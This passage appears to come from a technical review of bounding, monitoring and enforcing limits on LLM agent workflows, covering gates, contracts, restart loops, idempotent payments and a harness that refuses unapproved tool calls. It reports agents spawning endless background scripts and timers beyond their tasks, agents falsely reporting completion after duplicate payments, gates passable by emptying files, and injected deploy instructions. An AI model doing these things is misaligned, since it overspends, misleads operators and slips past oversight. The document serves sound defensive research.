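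The theorem does not fully match the published scheduler. The definition of DONE requires every step to pass, but the scheduler also returns DONE when the workflow has skipped some steps, and a skipped step has no verdict. We can therefore safely conclude from DONE only that every *finished* step has a recorded pass.

Someone who wasn't present during the run can check the log later. Each entry contains a hash, a short fingerprint, of the entry before it, so if someone changes an old entry, its hash will no longer match the one in the next entry unless they also rewrite everything after it. No later entry contains the last entry's hash, so somebody has to keep a copy of that hash elsewhere. After a repair, a reader should also check each step's latest verdict, because an earlier pass may apply to work that the worker has since replaced.

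### Gates that pass an empty file

The theorem guarantees a verdict, but not a correct one. So Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the gates in their own catalogue of 69 loops and found 47 defects in gates that had already passed review and shipped.

One gate checked that an account ledger balanced and that every transaction had a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so a worker could pass by deleting every transaction. Another gate checked for invented legal citations, but it found citations only by searching for the law reporters named in its reference file. It missed citations to any other reporter, and it passed a document that cited a made-up case.

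The 47 consist of 20 gates that accepted bad work, 14 that still did so after a partial fix, 11 that returned an inconclusive result when they should have rejected the work, and two that rejected good work. The total is therefore a count of defects, and some gates may be counted more than once. The paper describes all 47 as checks that pass when the thing they check is missing, but that can't be true of the two that rejected good work.

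After the repairs, the gates accepted none of 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work. Simple programs had damaged 171 of them, mostly by emptying files or filling them with junk. AI agents that could see a loop's purpose but not its gate wrote the other 38. Because the same tests had guided the repairs, the result mainly shows that these tests could reveal no further faults in the gates.

Bhardwaj and colleagues then froze the gates and tested them on a new kind of damage, which kept a document's structure but removed its content. The gates accepted 14 of 60 damaged files (23.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 14.4% to 35.4%). The first count was 21 of 67, but seven of those files turned out to meet their requirements. (Deleting the body of a test also deletes any forbidden `sleep` command inside it.) Three of the 14 were legal documents with the right headings and no text underneath.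 The researchers had already fixed this defect in another gate but had not checked similar gates for it.

### More attempts, more chances to slip through

A limit on attempts makes the loop stop, but every attempt is also another chance for bad work to get past the gate. If each defective attempt passes with probability α, independently of the others, then at least one of m attempts passes with probability

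1 − (1 − α)^m.

With α = 23.3% and five attempts, this is 1 − 0.767⁵ ≈ 73%. The ends of the confidence interval give 54% and 89%. The loop stops the first time the gate passes an attempt, so one wrong pass is enough to end it.

The 73% figure assumes that attempts are independent, which is doubtful here. These gates are deterministic, so resubmitting the same bad file gets the same result every time. The 60 damaged files also came from 54 different loops, so the 23.3% may mostly reflect how many gates accept hollow documents. If 23.3% of gates always accepted them and the rest never did, five attempts would be no more likely to get one accepted than a single attempt. But a worker that reads each rejection and adjusts may get a bad file accepted sooner than independent attempts would. Nobody has measured how the rate changes from one attempt to the next, and the damage was artificial, so the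 73% is a reason for caution when setting retry limits but not a forecast.

Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that if work must pass both a fixed gate and a second judge, such as a model reviewer, adding the judge can't raise the rate of false acceptances, however bad the judge is. It can only raise the rate of false rejections. Their software permits no other way of combining the two checks. But the theorem covers only a single piece of work. In a loop, if the judge wrongly rejects a good first draft, the worker writes another, and a bad second draft may pass both checks.

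### Contracts between steps

Gates check each result after the fact. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4Agent*, released in June, try to find some failures before the run by checking whether each step will receive what it needs. Their library, written for the proof assistant Lean, has three layers:

| Layer | When it runs | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Before the run | Steps are reachable, and every variable a step reads comes from somewhere |
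| Contracts | Before the run | Earlier steps promise everything that later steps require |
| Trajectory | After the run | Each step kept its promise in this particular run |

Each contract has preconditions, which must hold before a step, and postconditions, which should hold after it. In the research pipeline, the worker's contract might guarantee a draft with a list of sources, and the reviewer's might require both. If the worker's contract doesn't mention sources, the second layer reports an error before anyone pays for a model call. In one real example, a coding workflow's `verify_fix` step needed evidence from an earlier step. Its instructions referred to that evidence, but each step ran without the conversation history, so `verify_fix` never received it.

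The second layer relies on an assumption named LLMExec. Under this assumption, if a step's preconditions hold, the model can produce a result that satisfies the step's postconditions. The formula states only that such a result *exists*. Read literally, the proof therefore shows that the workflow can succeed if each step produces such a result, much like the first condition of soundness, but it doesn't show that any step will produce one.

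The third layer checks the record of a run for conditions that were not met. Lean or ordinary code can check most conditions, but 158 of the 1,460 in the evaluated workflows need a language model's judgement.

A language model writes the contracts from the plain-English instructions, and the formal proof starts only after that. When Wang and colleagues reviewed the 1,460 conditions by hand, they found 36 errors (2.5%), and correcting them changed none of the verdicts on the 12 workflows. However, 34 of the errors made a condition too permissive, which could let a bad workflow pass.

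Do workflows that pass the check work better? For each of two benchmarks, the researchers picked three workflows that passed and three that failed from a pool of 40 that Claude Opus 4.6 had generated. They ran them with five models:

| Benchmark | Workflows that passed | Workflows that failed | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hard software problems | 58.3% solved | 43.5% solved | 14.8 points (10.0 to 19.6) |
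| 100 questions about AI papers | 36.6% correct | 27.5% correct | 9.1 points (5.7 to 13.1) |

Each group has only three workflows, so one unusually bad workflow could account for much of a gap between groups. The repair experiments are more convincing because each one changes a single workflow. Restoring the missing conversation history in a failed coding workflow raised GPT-5.2's score from 52% to 62% and GLM-5's from 48% to 60%. Passing the missing reasons to the final step of a question-answering workflow raised GLM-5's score from 22% to 43%.

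A companion method, LeanEvolve, rewrites a workflow after a failed run and tries the same problem again. It solved another 7.5% of the software problems on average, though some of that gain may come from having a second attempt that can use the test results. On 20 paper questions that the workflows first got wrong, revisions guided by the formal check fixed about 22%, compared with 15% for revisions by a model alone.

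## Tool side effects, human restarts and other events outside the model

Running a failed workflow again, as LeanEvolve does, gives it a full new budget. The four-step workflow with two repairs makes at most 39 attempts per run. If someone restarts it k times, it can make up to 39(k + 1) attempts, and nothing in the workflow limits k. With ten restarts, it can make up to 429 attempts and cost up to $643.50, based on the earlier maximum of $58.50 per run.

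Bhardwaj and colleagues, who proved the bound that gives the 39, point out that the per-request limit in Microsoft's Agent Framework covers only one request. Their own bound covers only one run, for much the same reason. A new run has a new log, so its repair counter starts at zero.

### Triggers in a Petri net

In a Petri net, an outside trigger is a transition with no input places that adds a mark to `start`. It can always fire, and a single firing gives a growing pair of markings, so the net is unbounded. No choice of positive weights gives a bound, because a transition that only adds marks raises every weighted sum. The earlier proofs avoid this by starting with one mark and leaving out the trigger, so they apply to only one run.

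In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents email accounts, chat and command-line access on a test server, and invited twenty researchers to try to break them over two weeks. One researcher kept sending an agent emails with attachments of about 10 MB. Handling each email was a small, finite task, but the attachments stayed in storage and filled it up. After about ten emails, the mail server stopped working.

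Restarts behave differently when each one waits for the previous run to end, as in Van der Aalst's joined net. For a sound workflow, this net is bounded but runs forever, so an operator who allows only one run at a time can prevent a backlog and still face costs that grow without limit.

### Timers, repository events and people

The shortest restart loop is one line of shell script, which Geoffrey Huntley published in 2025 as the "Ralph Wiggum" technique:

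`while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done`

The script starts a new Claude Code session with the same instructions whenever the previous one ends, so it would never stop even if every session were proven to terminate.

Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, looked for automatic restarts in 36,487 software repositories and confirmed them in 217. Repository events, mostly new pull requests, started the agents in 180 of these, timers in 21, and both in 15. The search found no budget files, but a closer reading of 256 candidate repositories, mostly by a language model, recorded a spending or turn limit in 101. The true number of restart loops is probably higher, because timers on a developer's own computer leave no trace in a repository. But a trigger doesn't always cost much. One project had logged 6,290 runs, but in those the researchers checked, the agent never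 started because it had nothing to do.

*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) proposes a written specification for each loop that names its trigger and stopping rule, and has every run end in a named state such as "success", "blocked" or "exhausted". This would make restarts easier to analyse because an analyst could see whether "exhausted" leads to a restart with a new budget, although the stopping rule ends only one run.

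The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that by default wakes an agent every 30 minutes, or 48 times a day. Early in the study, the owner of two agents saw them replying to each other, took it for an infinite loop and shut one down. It later turned out that a user had been stepping in every few messages and prompting them to continue. The researchers then tried to cause a real loop:

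| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Check for changed files until nothing changes | The agent stopped after about three minutes |
| Write a timestamp into a file and monitor that file | The agent started two endless background scripts and reported "Setup Complete!" |
| Compare notes with another agent | The other agent treated its own messages as someone else's, and the exchange ended after about six minutes |
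| Answer each message from the other agent with a follow-up question | The exchange lasted at least nine days, and one agent set up a timer to check for messages indefinitely |

The nine-day conversation used only about 60,000 tokens, which would cost 60 cents even at GPT-4o's output price. The background scripts are a bigger problem for a proof, because they kept running after the agent had finished its task. A tool that can start background processes or timers can create triggers that don't appear in the extracted graph.

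This is evidence that such loops can happen, but it doesn't show that they are common. The researchers asked for them, and the agents rarely arranged their own future work without instructions. Scheduled jobs also failed so often that people had to restart them by hand.

### Two workflows that each stop

Suppose that when an email reaches a company's support inbox, workflow A's agent files a ticket and the run ends. For each new ticket, workflow B's agent emails an update to whoever filed it, and that run ends too. But A files its tickets under the support inbox's own address, so B's update goes to that inbox and starts A again.

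```
email ───► [A: file ticket] ───► ticket
  ▲                                │
  └─────── [B: send update] ◄──────┘
```

Neither workflow's own net contains this loop. In A's net, filing a ticket is a tool call that returns "OK", and in B's net, so is sending an email. Each net lacks one arrow, which appears as a +1 in the combined matrix:

| | file (A) | update (B) |
|---|---|---|
| `email` | −1 | +1, missing from B's net |
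| `ticket` | +1, missing from A's net | −1 |

When the two entries are missing, each transition only removes a mark, so a weight of 1 on each place proves that both workflows stop. When they are included, firing each transition once leaves both places unchanged, so by Farkas' lemma no weights can prove termination, and a single email can keep the pair running forever.

The tools that look for endless loops would not report this one. Chen and colleagues define their analysis for a single workflow. Hou and colleagues exclude loops that a person drives or that are part of the normal operation of a service. This is sensible for counting bugs in agent code, but we can't learn about such loops from their 68 failures.

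An analyst can find the missing arrows by listing the events that trigger each workflow and everything its tools can change, then drawing an arrow wherever a change can cause one of those events. The usual search for cycles works on the combined graph. A tool that can run any shell command needs an arrow to almost every trigger, so the search will raise many false alarms. Narrower tools need fewer arrows. For example, if B's mail tool blocks messages to automated inboxes, the loop between A and B disappears.

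Some cycles between workflows are harmless. *World of Workflows* (2026) describes two workflows in ServiceNow, a platform for automating company processes. The first starts when a person's equipment changes, and lowers their clearance level by one if they have more than three items. The second starts when a clearance level changes, and removes any item that requires a higher clearance than the person now has. That removal changes the person's equipment, so it can start the first workflow again. If the person has n items and nobody assigns more, the second workflow can remove items at most n times, so the cycle ends. But this argument fails if an agent instructed to make sure the person has the equipment keeps giving it back, as it might.

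Other cycles include human steps. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes agents in Microsoft's dotnet/runtime project that run on separate schedules and share information through issues and pull requests. One workflow proposes changes to the other agents' instructions, based on their results and on feedback from maintainers. Its changes affect later runs only after review, so the cycle can't repeat faster than people approve the changes.

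### A payment that may have gone through

A bound of 39 attempts also limits how often a run can repeat a payment, but 39 payments would still be too many, and stopping the run doesn't refund them.

Repeats often begin with a timeout. If a payment service doesn't answer, the request may have got lost, it may have succeeded without the reply arriving, or it may still be under way. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how nine models handle such faults in 25,930 simulated episodes with services for billing, email, deployment and other tasks. Six frontier models repeated the action at very different rates:

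| What happened to the first request | Episodes with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| It succeeded, but the reply got lost | 0.5% |
| It was still under way at the timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

The models usually checked whether the action had happened before trying again. That works in the first case. In the second, the check finds nothing because the request hasn't taken effect yet, and in the third, there is no error to prompt a check.

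Li proves that no amount of checking can solve the second case without a known limit on the delay. Suppose an agent always completes a lost payment within an hour, which requires sending the request again within that hour. Now suppose the first request is only delayed and goes through after two hours. Until then, every check returns the same result as if the request were lost, so the agent sends it again and the customer pays twice.

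If the maximum delay is known, the agent can wait that long and then check. But waiting is slow and unreliable when delays have a heavy tail. In Li's simulation with delays of up to two hours, waiting for up to an hour produced exactly one effect in 84% of episodes, and the average episode took 50 minutes.

An idempotency key, a label that the client attaches to a request, works better. The service carries out a request with a given key at most once and answers repeats with the original result. When every service in Li's simulation accepted keys, the share of episodes with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent no key the first time or changed the key when they retried. None of the 432 retries of delayed requests that reused the original key caused a duplicate.

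So the orchestrator should create the key, not the model. But how? *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it from the agent's name, the type of action, its content and a time interval:

k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)

A retry in the next time interval or a restart the next day gets a new key and may repeat the payment. The key also changes if the model rewords an email between attempts. Two separate purchases of the same item within one interval get the same key, so the second never happens. A key such as "invoice 1041, first payment" avoids these problems because it stays the same in every attempt and every run. The service also has to store the key for as long as someone might restart the workflow.

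A bound on attempts weakens the guarantee that keys provide. Li proves that keys give exactly one effect if the client keeps resending the request until the service confirms it. A workflow limited to five attempts may have to give up before then. In that case it can guarantee at most one payment, rather than exactly one, and it should end in a state that shows the operator that the outcome is unknown.

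The agent's own report is no substitute for that state. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. (Li injected the faults deliberately, so none of these rates shows how often agents pay twice in practice.)

### Undoing and replaying

A compensation, such as a refund or a cancellation, can reverse some side effects. A saga pairs each step of a workflow with its compensation, and if a later step fails, the orchestrator runs the compensations in reverse order. Li still counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate, because the customer had paid twice until the refund. An email can't be unsent, so the best available compensation is an apology.

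Compensations are also tool calls that can fail, cost money and trigger other workflows, so the bound has to include them. If each of the 39 attempts makes one change and the orchestrator tries up to three times to undo each change, a run can make up to 117 more calls.

Deterministic replay lets a workflow resume after a crash. The orchestrator records the result of every model call and tool call in a permanent log. After a crash, it reruns the workflow's code from the beginning but takes the results from the log instead of repeating the calls. The code returns to the point where it stopped, provided that it always makes the same decisions given the same results.

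If the program crashes after making a payment but before logging the result, the replayed run pays again. *Work Agents* (2026) recommends that a resumed agent inspect what actually happened before it retries, but by Li's proof this isn't enough if the payment is still under way. An idempotency key prevents the second payment. Replay only helps when the orchestrator resumes an old run. If a person clicks "start" instead, the new run has an empty log and makes every call again.

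### Agents that share data

Overlapping runs can also interfere with each other through shared data. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) describes four ways this can happen. Khan, who also wrote *Token Budgets*, uses TLA+, a mathematical language for specifying systems, and its model checker TLC. In the model, an agent reads shared data, takes time to generate a response, and then writes its result.

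| Anomaly | Example |
|---|---|
| Stale generation | An agent reads a trip date of 14 June, the user changes it to 21 June while the model is writing, and the agent books the 14th |
| Phantom tool | An agent plans to use a tool, but someone removes it before the call |
| Causal cascade | A step keeps its result even though it relied on another step that the system has since cancelled |
| Tool-effect reordering | The agent asks for a new database and then for live traffic, but the traffic starts first |

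TLC found an example of each anomaly with no more than two agents, two pieces of shared data and four operations. These examples also apply to larger systems, because any extra agents can stay idle. However, finding no problem in a small model doesn't rule one out in a larger system. Khan therefore used a separate verification tool, Verus, to prove that the detection programs match their specifications and that suitable designs prevent the anomalies.

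Tool calls can take effect out of order in LangGraph because its standard component runs all the calls a model requests in one reply at the same time. Khan gave models a database task with five steps that had to happen in order. GPT-4o mini requested several steps at once in all 30 trials, and they took effect in the wrong order in 22. Claude Haiku 4.5 requested one step at a time and had no such failures. The transcript always listed the results in the right order, so a developer reading it would not have noticed the failures. Running the calls one after another fixed the problem. The tools and their delays were simulated, so 22 out of 30 is not an estimate of how often this happens in real systems.

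Lost updates are simpler and matter more for bounds. Khan had four agents add their next step to a shared note in Letta, a framework for agents with long-term memory. Over six rounds, 18 of the 24 additions disappeared because the agents overwrote each other's work. A restart counter could lose updates in the same way, so it needs a lock, as the shared Python budget did.

Preventing the anomalies uses more tokens. Locking shared data while an agent works raised token use to at most 1.6 times the normal amount with GPT-4o and 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Rejecting a write if the data has changed in the meantime, instead of locking, added about 8% on one workload. But after a rejection, the model has to generate its response again, which creates another retry loop. This loop needs its own limit because Khan's theorems prove only that certain bad states never occur, and don't guarantee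 that every agent eventually gets its write accepted.

The proofs also cover only the shared data. Cancelling an operation can't retract an email or a payment it has already sent. Khan has not implemented idempotency or timeouts for real tools, and has not established how often the anomalies occur in production.

### Email had this problem first

Two out-of-office programs can reply to each other forever. *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004) is an internet standard written to reduce such problems. It also describes a worse case, "sorcerer's apprentice mode", in which each message causes several new ones.

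The standard's main remedy is the Auto-Submitted header, which marks a message as generated by a program so that other programs can leave it unanswered. An earlier draft by Moore also forbids a program from answering every message it receives. Both rules work only if programs follow them. The software vendor Namtuk, for example, supports the standard to prevent mail loops but lets customers turn that support off.

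With this header, workflow A would ignore B's update and the loop would end after one round. But many agents are supposed to answer other agents, and a header that forbids all automatic replies would prevent that. Those systems need something like the reply counter that stops two agents from answering each other endlessly.

### Counting hops

A hop counter applies the same idea to runs. It increases by one whenever a message causes another run. Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses one to detect loops in Lambda, its service for running code in response to events. This loop detection is on by default, and AWS extended it to all its commercial regions in August (AWS, 2026).

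A message header carries the count. In an example from AWS, the header contains `Lineage=43e12f0f:5`, where the first part identifies a function and the 5 means the same original event has already started this function five times. After about 16 starts, AWS blocks the next one.

This would stop the loop between A and B if they exchanged messages through Amazon's supported queues and storage. An ordinary email or ticket system probably wouldn't pass the header on, so the count would restart with every message. According to AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops*, the detection covers only "certain types" of loops, and developers can turn it off for functions that call themselves on purpose.

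A hop limit caps the length of a chain of runs, but not the total number of runs. If every run triggers two more, a limit of 16 allows 2¹⁶ − 1 = 65,535 runs. At 39 attempts per run, that makes more than 2.5 million attempts. Credits do cap the total. Each run uses up one credit and divides the rest among the messages it sends, so 16 credits allow at most 16 runs.

### Limits that outlast a run

Here is what the available remedies achieve for a workflow that makes at most 39 attempts per run:

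| Remedy | Resulting bound | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A finite supply of triggers, such as 200 invoices | 7,800 attempts in total | Nothing else can start a run |
| A rate limit of ten runs per hour | 390 attempts for each hour's runs, but no total | Every trigger passes through the limiter |
| One budget of 500 attempts for all runs | 500 attempts in total | Nobody refills it, and no update gets lost |
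| A hop limit of 16 | 624 attempts per outside event, if each run triggers at most one other | Every channel passes the counter on |

The termination proof works again if the number of triggers is finite. In the net, the trigger transition gets an input place with 200 marks, one for each waiting trigger. The ranking function for one run starts at 41, so if each waiting trigger has a weight of 42, starting a run lowers the total by 1.

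A rate limit doesn't restore it, because ten runs an hour still allow about 3.4 million attempts in a year. But the limit caps spending at $585 for each hour's runs, which gives someone time to notice the problem. A budget that refills every month is also a rate limit.

A budget shared by all runs gives the strongest bound, but it leaves open what to do with triggers that arrive after the budget runs out. The orchestrator can queue them for a person to review. If that person replays the queue with a new budget, the proof starts over.

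The remaining option is to state an assumption about what happens outside the model, as Gu and Zhu do for their controller. Their safety proof applies to the running system only if the net tracks that system faithfully and no action or event bypasses the controller.

Such assumptions can be circular. A's developer can prove that A stops if B sends it only finitely many emails, and B's developer that B stops if A files only finitely many tickets. Both proofs are correct, but the pair can still run forever because each assumption depends on the other.

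Numbers can break the circle. Suppose A files at most two tickets per email, and B sends only one summary email for every ten tickets. If 100 emails come from outside and x is the number of emails so far, including B's summaries, then A has filed at most 2x tickets and B has sent at most 2x/10 emails. Therefore

x ≤ 100 + 0.2x,

which gives x ≤ 125. This holds at every moment, so the pair can never process more than 125 emails. The developers of A and B each have to guarantee only their own ratio.

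### Waiting for a person

While a run waits for someone's approval, it makes no attempts and spends no money, so it doesn't use up its budget. Its ranking function doesn't decrease either, because the run takes no steps. The proof guarantees that only finitely many steps remain, but it doesn't limit the wait before the next one, which may last months.

If no one responds to an approval request, only a timeout can end the wait. The orchestrator can set a deadline and, when it passes, cancel the action or ask someone else. It could also treat silence as approval, but that would defeat most of the purpose of asking.

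The answer may also arrive late. Suppose the deadline is five o'clock and the manager clicks "approve" a minute later. If the approval names the run and the exact action, the orchestrator can discard it. Otherwise it becomes another leftover approval that a later run can use.

Li's experiment shows that a reliable human operator can help prevent duplicate actions. When a service offered no way to check whether an action had happened, the frontier models asked the operator in 87% of cases. They caused duplicates in 13%, compared with about 30% when they could check for themselves. But the operator was simulated, normally answered after 15 minutes, and always knew what had happened.

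Real reviewers get tired and fall behind. Lulla and colleagues cite developers who say that agents working overnight open more pull requests than their teams can review, and that approval then becomes a "rubber stamp". They also cite an engineer at the payments company Stripe, who says that its agents write about 1,300 pull requests a week. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take 325 hours a week, or about eight full-time reviewers. A team that could review only 1,000 a week would fall 300 further behind each week, even if every agent run stopped within its budget. To keep the queue bounded, the orchestrator must not start new runs while too many results are waiting for review.

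## Enforcing the proved limits while the workflow runs

A rule such as "start no new runs while too many results are waiting" works only if some software refuses the step that would break it. Every proved bound depends on the same kind of enforcement. The research pipeline with ten credits makes at most 21 model calls because every draft in the net uses a credit. If the real orchestrator starts the worker without deducting a credit, the proof is still correct for the net, but it no longer guarantees the limit for the running program.

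Enforcement closes this gap by checking each step against the model before running it. It also makes some modelling mistakes less harmful. If the workflow tries to take an edge that is missing from the extracted graph, an orchestrator that permits only the graph's edges blocks the step, so the run may get stuck but can't exceed the bound.

### What the frameworks count

Most frameworks come with a limit, but they count different things:

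| System | What the limit counts | Does it cover sub-agents? |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (`recursion_limit`) | Steps of the graph in one run | Not if a step starts a separate graph run |
| OpenAI Agents SDK (`max_turns`) | Rounds of the agent loop in one run | After a handoff, yes; inside an agent used as a tool, no |
| CrewAI (`max_iter`) | One agent's iterations on a task | No, each agent has its own |
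| Microsoft's Agent Framework | Rounds of function calls in one request | Only within that request |
| Temporal (`scheduleToCloseTimeout`) | Time spent on one activity, including its retries | No, each activity has its own |

In the OpenAI SDK, a turn is one model call plus any tool calls the model requests. According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, a handoff switches to another agent but continues the same loop, so two agents that keep handing over to each other share one limit. An agent used as a tool starts its own loop. If the outer agent has ten turns and calls one such tool in each, and every inner loop also allows ten turns, the run can make 10 + 10 × 10 = 110 model calls. The user's next message starts a new run with a new count.

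LangGraph counts steps that run in parallel as one step toward its limit. Its `Send` command, which LangChain's *Graph API overview* recommends for splitting up work during a run, could therefore start a hundred workers at once and use only one step.

The frameworks also differ in what happens at the limit. LangGraph stops with an error, which LangChain's *GraphRecursionError* describes as protection against infinite loops. If a complex graph reaches the limit without being in an infinite loop, LangChain suggests raising the limit, for example to 1,000. That may be reasonable, but any proof that used the old limit then needs updating.

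The OpenAI SDK also raises an error, unless the developer supplies a function that returns a prepared answer. In a forum post, *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a user complains that after this error they couldn't retrieve the work the agent had already done. CrewAI's limit, which Hou and colleagues list alongside those of LangGraph and OpenAI, makes the agent give its best answer so far. That saves the work but can make an unfinished answer look finished.

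Temporal is a durable-execution system, meaning it saves a workflow's progress so the workflow can resume after a crash. A time limit on an activity (an individual step, such as a model call) doesn't determine how many times Temporal may retry it, so a cost bound also needs a maximum number of attempts. Bhardwaj and colleagues found no ceiling on tokens or running time in Microsoft's documentation from August 2026, and an optional feature for repeating an agent's work was still experimental.

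It is safer to set every limit explicitly than to base a proof on defaults, which vary widely and can change with an upgrade. The OpenAI SDK has used a default of 10 turns, while LangGraph for Python raised its default from 25 steps to 1,000 in version 1.0.6. Temporal retries an activity without limit unless the developer sets one.

### Limits that nothing enforces

Declaring a limit isn't enough either, because the software may not enforce it. Six times, Bhardwaj and colleagues found a limit or guarantee in their own project that they had declared but that nothing enforced. In the clearest example, all 69 of their loops declared a time limit. The software validated the limit, displayed it before the run and recorded it afterwards, but checked it only between attempts. One loop with a 120-second limit spent more than 300 seconds on a single attempt, until an unrelated default timeout ended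 it.

The missing check had also hidden that the time limits were too short. In 65 of the 69 loops, the limit was 60 seconds for up to ten attempts. The demonstration worker took about 0.4 seconds per attempt, so every test passed. Real agents from four providers took a median of 48.3 seconds per turn, and the slowest of 31 turns took 270.6 seconds. Ten median turns would take about eight minutes. One median turn does fit in 60 seconds, so the paper's claim that no loop's limit could fit even one real turn is an exaggeration. The loops now allow 90 seconds per attempt.

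The rule that stops a loop after several attempts without progress had also failed for agents that run as separate processes. The software compared the files after each attempt with a snapshot from the start of the run, so one early change made every later attempt look productive. In another case, a theorem about the tamper-evident log was correct, but for four releases the software didn't write the hashes that the theorem relied on.

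Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend asking, for every limit, which test would fail if someone deleted the code that enforces it. When they removed the repaired time check, a loop with a two-second limit ran for 60.1 seconds, and the test failed.

### Counters that survive a crash

Bhardwaj and colleagues' orchestrator counts repairs from the saved log. It writes each new repair to the log before resetting the steps. If it crashes in between, the log may show one repair too many, which can't break the bound. If it reset the steps first, a crash could leave a repair uncounted.

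The published procedure for attempts uses the riskier order, logging each attempt only after the gate's verdict. If a crash interrupts an attempt, the log has no entry for it. Implemented as written, the procedure could let a worker that crashes the whole program every time keep trying forever, if something restarts the program. An orchestrator can prevent this by logging each attempt before it begins.

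### Stopping in the middle of an attempt

The repaired time limit applies during attempts as well as between them. Suppose a loop has a limit of 960 seconds, with 900 for the worker (ten attempts at 90 seconds each) and 60 in reserve. Before each attempt, the orchestrator checks how much of the worker's 900 seconds remains, and it stops the worker when that time runs out. The worker then gets one last turn of at most 60 seconds to write a handover note. Without the note, the next run might start from scratch and run out of time at the same point.

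The reserve for the note is part of the declared 960 seconds. If it were added to them, the real limit would be higher than the one the operator approved. A failed note doesn't change the outcome of the run. The emergency stop produces no note, because it is meant to stop spending immediately.

The gate is allowed to overrun because a check that the orchestrator cut off halfway would produce neither a pass nor a rejection. The gate therefore has a separate timeout, which in Bhardwaj and colleagues' software equals the whole declared limit. A gate that starts just before 900 seconds could run until almost 1,860, nearly twice the limit. It would also use up the reserve and leave no time for a note. Operators can set a shorter timeout, as long as the gate still has time to finish.

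### A harness between the model and its tools

Limits on time and attempts can't express rules such as "deploy only after approval". In October 2026, Gu and Zhu proposed an execution harness for such rules. It sits between the model and its tools and updates a Petri net as the agent works. When the model proposes a tool call, the harness checks four conditions:

1. The proposal corresponds to a transition in the net.
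2. A validator accepts the arguments, for example because the recipient is on an approved list.
3. The marks that the transition needs are present.
4. A supervisor, which looks ahead for trouble, permits the transition.

If all four conditions hold, the harness runs the tool and moves the marks. Otherwise it returns an error, and the model may propose something else. The wording of the request doesn't affect the marks. If an instruction hidden in a document causes the model to request a deployment, the harness still returns an error when the approval is missing.

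The place for unused approvals in their release agent's net is a monitor place, which is a place added to enforce a rule. It works like this:

| Event | Harness's response | Approvals left |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes a deployment | Refuses | 0 |
| Manager approves | Adds a mark | 1 |
| Agent proposes a deployment | Deploys and removes the mark | 0 |
| Agent proposes another | Refuses | 0 |

The number of marks always equals approvals minus deployments. Since it can't fall below zero, deployments can't exceed approvals, however many there are.

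The same method works for any cap on a weighted count of events. The monitor place starts with as many marks as the cap. An event that raises the count removes marks, and an event that lowers it adds marks. A budget is the simplest case because no event lowers the count.

Storing an approval as a yes-or-no flag works less well because reading a flag doesn't use it up, so one approval could authorise any number of deployments. A mark can also carry a fingerprint of the approved software, which prevents the agent from using an approval for one version to deploy another.

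Gu and Zhu tested the harness with a script that played the agent and sometimes followed an injected instruction to deploy immediately. The harness allowed no unapproved deployments in 10,000 simulated runs per setting, as the net guarantees. It also refused about 1.5 legitimate but premature requests per run. With a hypothetical filter that blocks only injected requests, about 15% of runs ended in an unapproved deployment even without injections, because the script sometimes tried to deploy too early.

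### Events that the harness can't refuse

A monitor place is enough if the harness can block every action that would break the rule. But the harness can't block a tool's result, a person's decision or an outage. Gu and Zhu model these as uncontrollable transitions. The term comes from supervisory control theory, which Peter Ramadge and Walter Wonham developed in the 1980s.

In the main example, no release may go live during a freeze, which begins whenever there is an incident. Checking for a freeze only before the rollout starts isn't enough, because an incident may begin mid-rollout, and the release would then go live during the freeze.

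The supervisor has to avoid such traps in advance. An algorithm finds them by working backwards through the net's reachable markings:

1. Forbid every marking that breaks the rule.
2. Forbid every marking from which an uncontrollable transition leads to a forbidden one.
3. Forbid every marking from which the run can't finish without passing through a forbidden one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

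The supervisor then permits every action that doesn't lead to a forbidden marking. If the starting marking is forbidden, no supervisor can keep the run both safe and able to finish. Otherwise, this supervisor is the most permissive one that can do both.

For an ordinary rollout, the algorithm forbids every marking in which a rollout is under way, so the supervisor never lets one start and the agent never releases anything. To fix this, Gu and Zhu split the rollout into two phases. The infrastructure first prepares the release, and the agent then publishes it in a separate step that the harness can refuse during a freeze. With this change, the algorithm forbids only two of the 32 reachable markings, and the agent can deploy.

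### From the net to the running system

If the supervisor keeps the net safe, then the running system is also safe under four assumptions. Gu and Zhu give examples of how each can fail:

| Assumption | Example of a failure | What can ensure it |
|---|---|---|
| The starting marking matches the real situation | The net starts with an approval that nobody gave | Careful modelling |
| Each real step changes the situation as the net predicts | The harness mistakes a command to delete the production database for one that deletes a test database | The software that matches proposals to transitions |
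| If a marking isn't forbidden, the real situation is safe | The modeller forgot to forbid a credential leak | Careful modelling |
| No action or event bypasses the harness | The agent deploys from a command line, or nobody reports an incident | Sandboxing, credentials that only a trusted program holds, and authenticated reports |

They think the software that matches proposals to transitions is the part most prone to error. The second assumption also requires the harness to process one action or event at a time, and each action to take effect as soon as the net records it. Remote services often break this requirement, as Li's delayed payments did. A modeller can represent such a payment as two transitions, one for sending the request, which the harness can refuse, and one for the payment taking effect, which it can't. The supervisor can then account for the delay, as it did for the rollout.

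If the harness observes an event that the net doesn't allow, it stops admitting actions and alerts a person. The harness can't respond to an incident that nobody reports. The safety proof doesn't cover the content of permitted actions, so an approved email could still contain a secret if the validator misses it.

Safety does not limit the cost either. When the harness refuses a proposal, the marks stay where they are and the model can propose again, so a net that allows only 20 tool calls might permit thousands of model calls. The cost is bounded only if refused proposals also use up a budget.

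### When a stricter supervisor is cheaper

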